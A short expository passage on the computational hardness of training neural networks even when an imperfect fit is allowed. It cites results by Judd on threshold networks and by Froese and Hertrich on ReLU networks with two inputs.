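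Some training problems remain hard even when an imperfect fit is acceptable. Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Stephen Judd that, for some irregular threshold networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify even two-thirds of the examples correctly. For ReLU networks with two inputs, Froese and Hertrich ruled out guarantees of an error within any constant factor of the minimum, but left open how hard it is to come within a fixed amount of the minimum.
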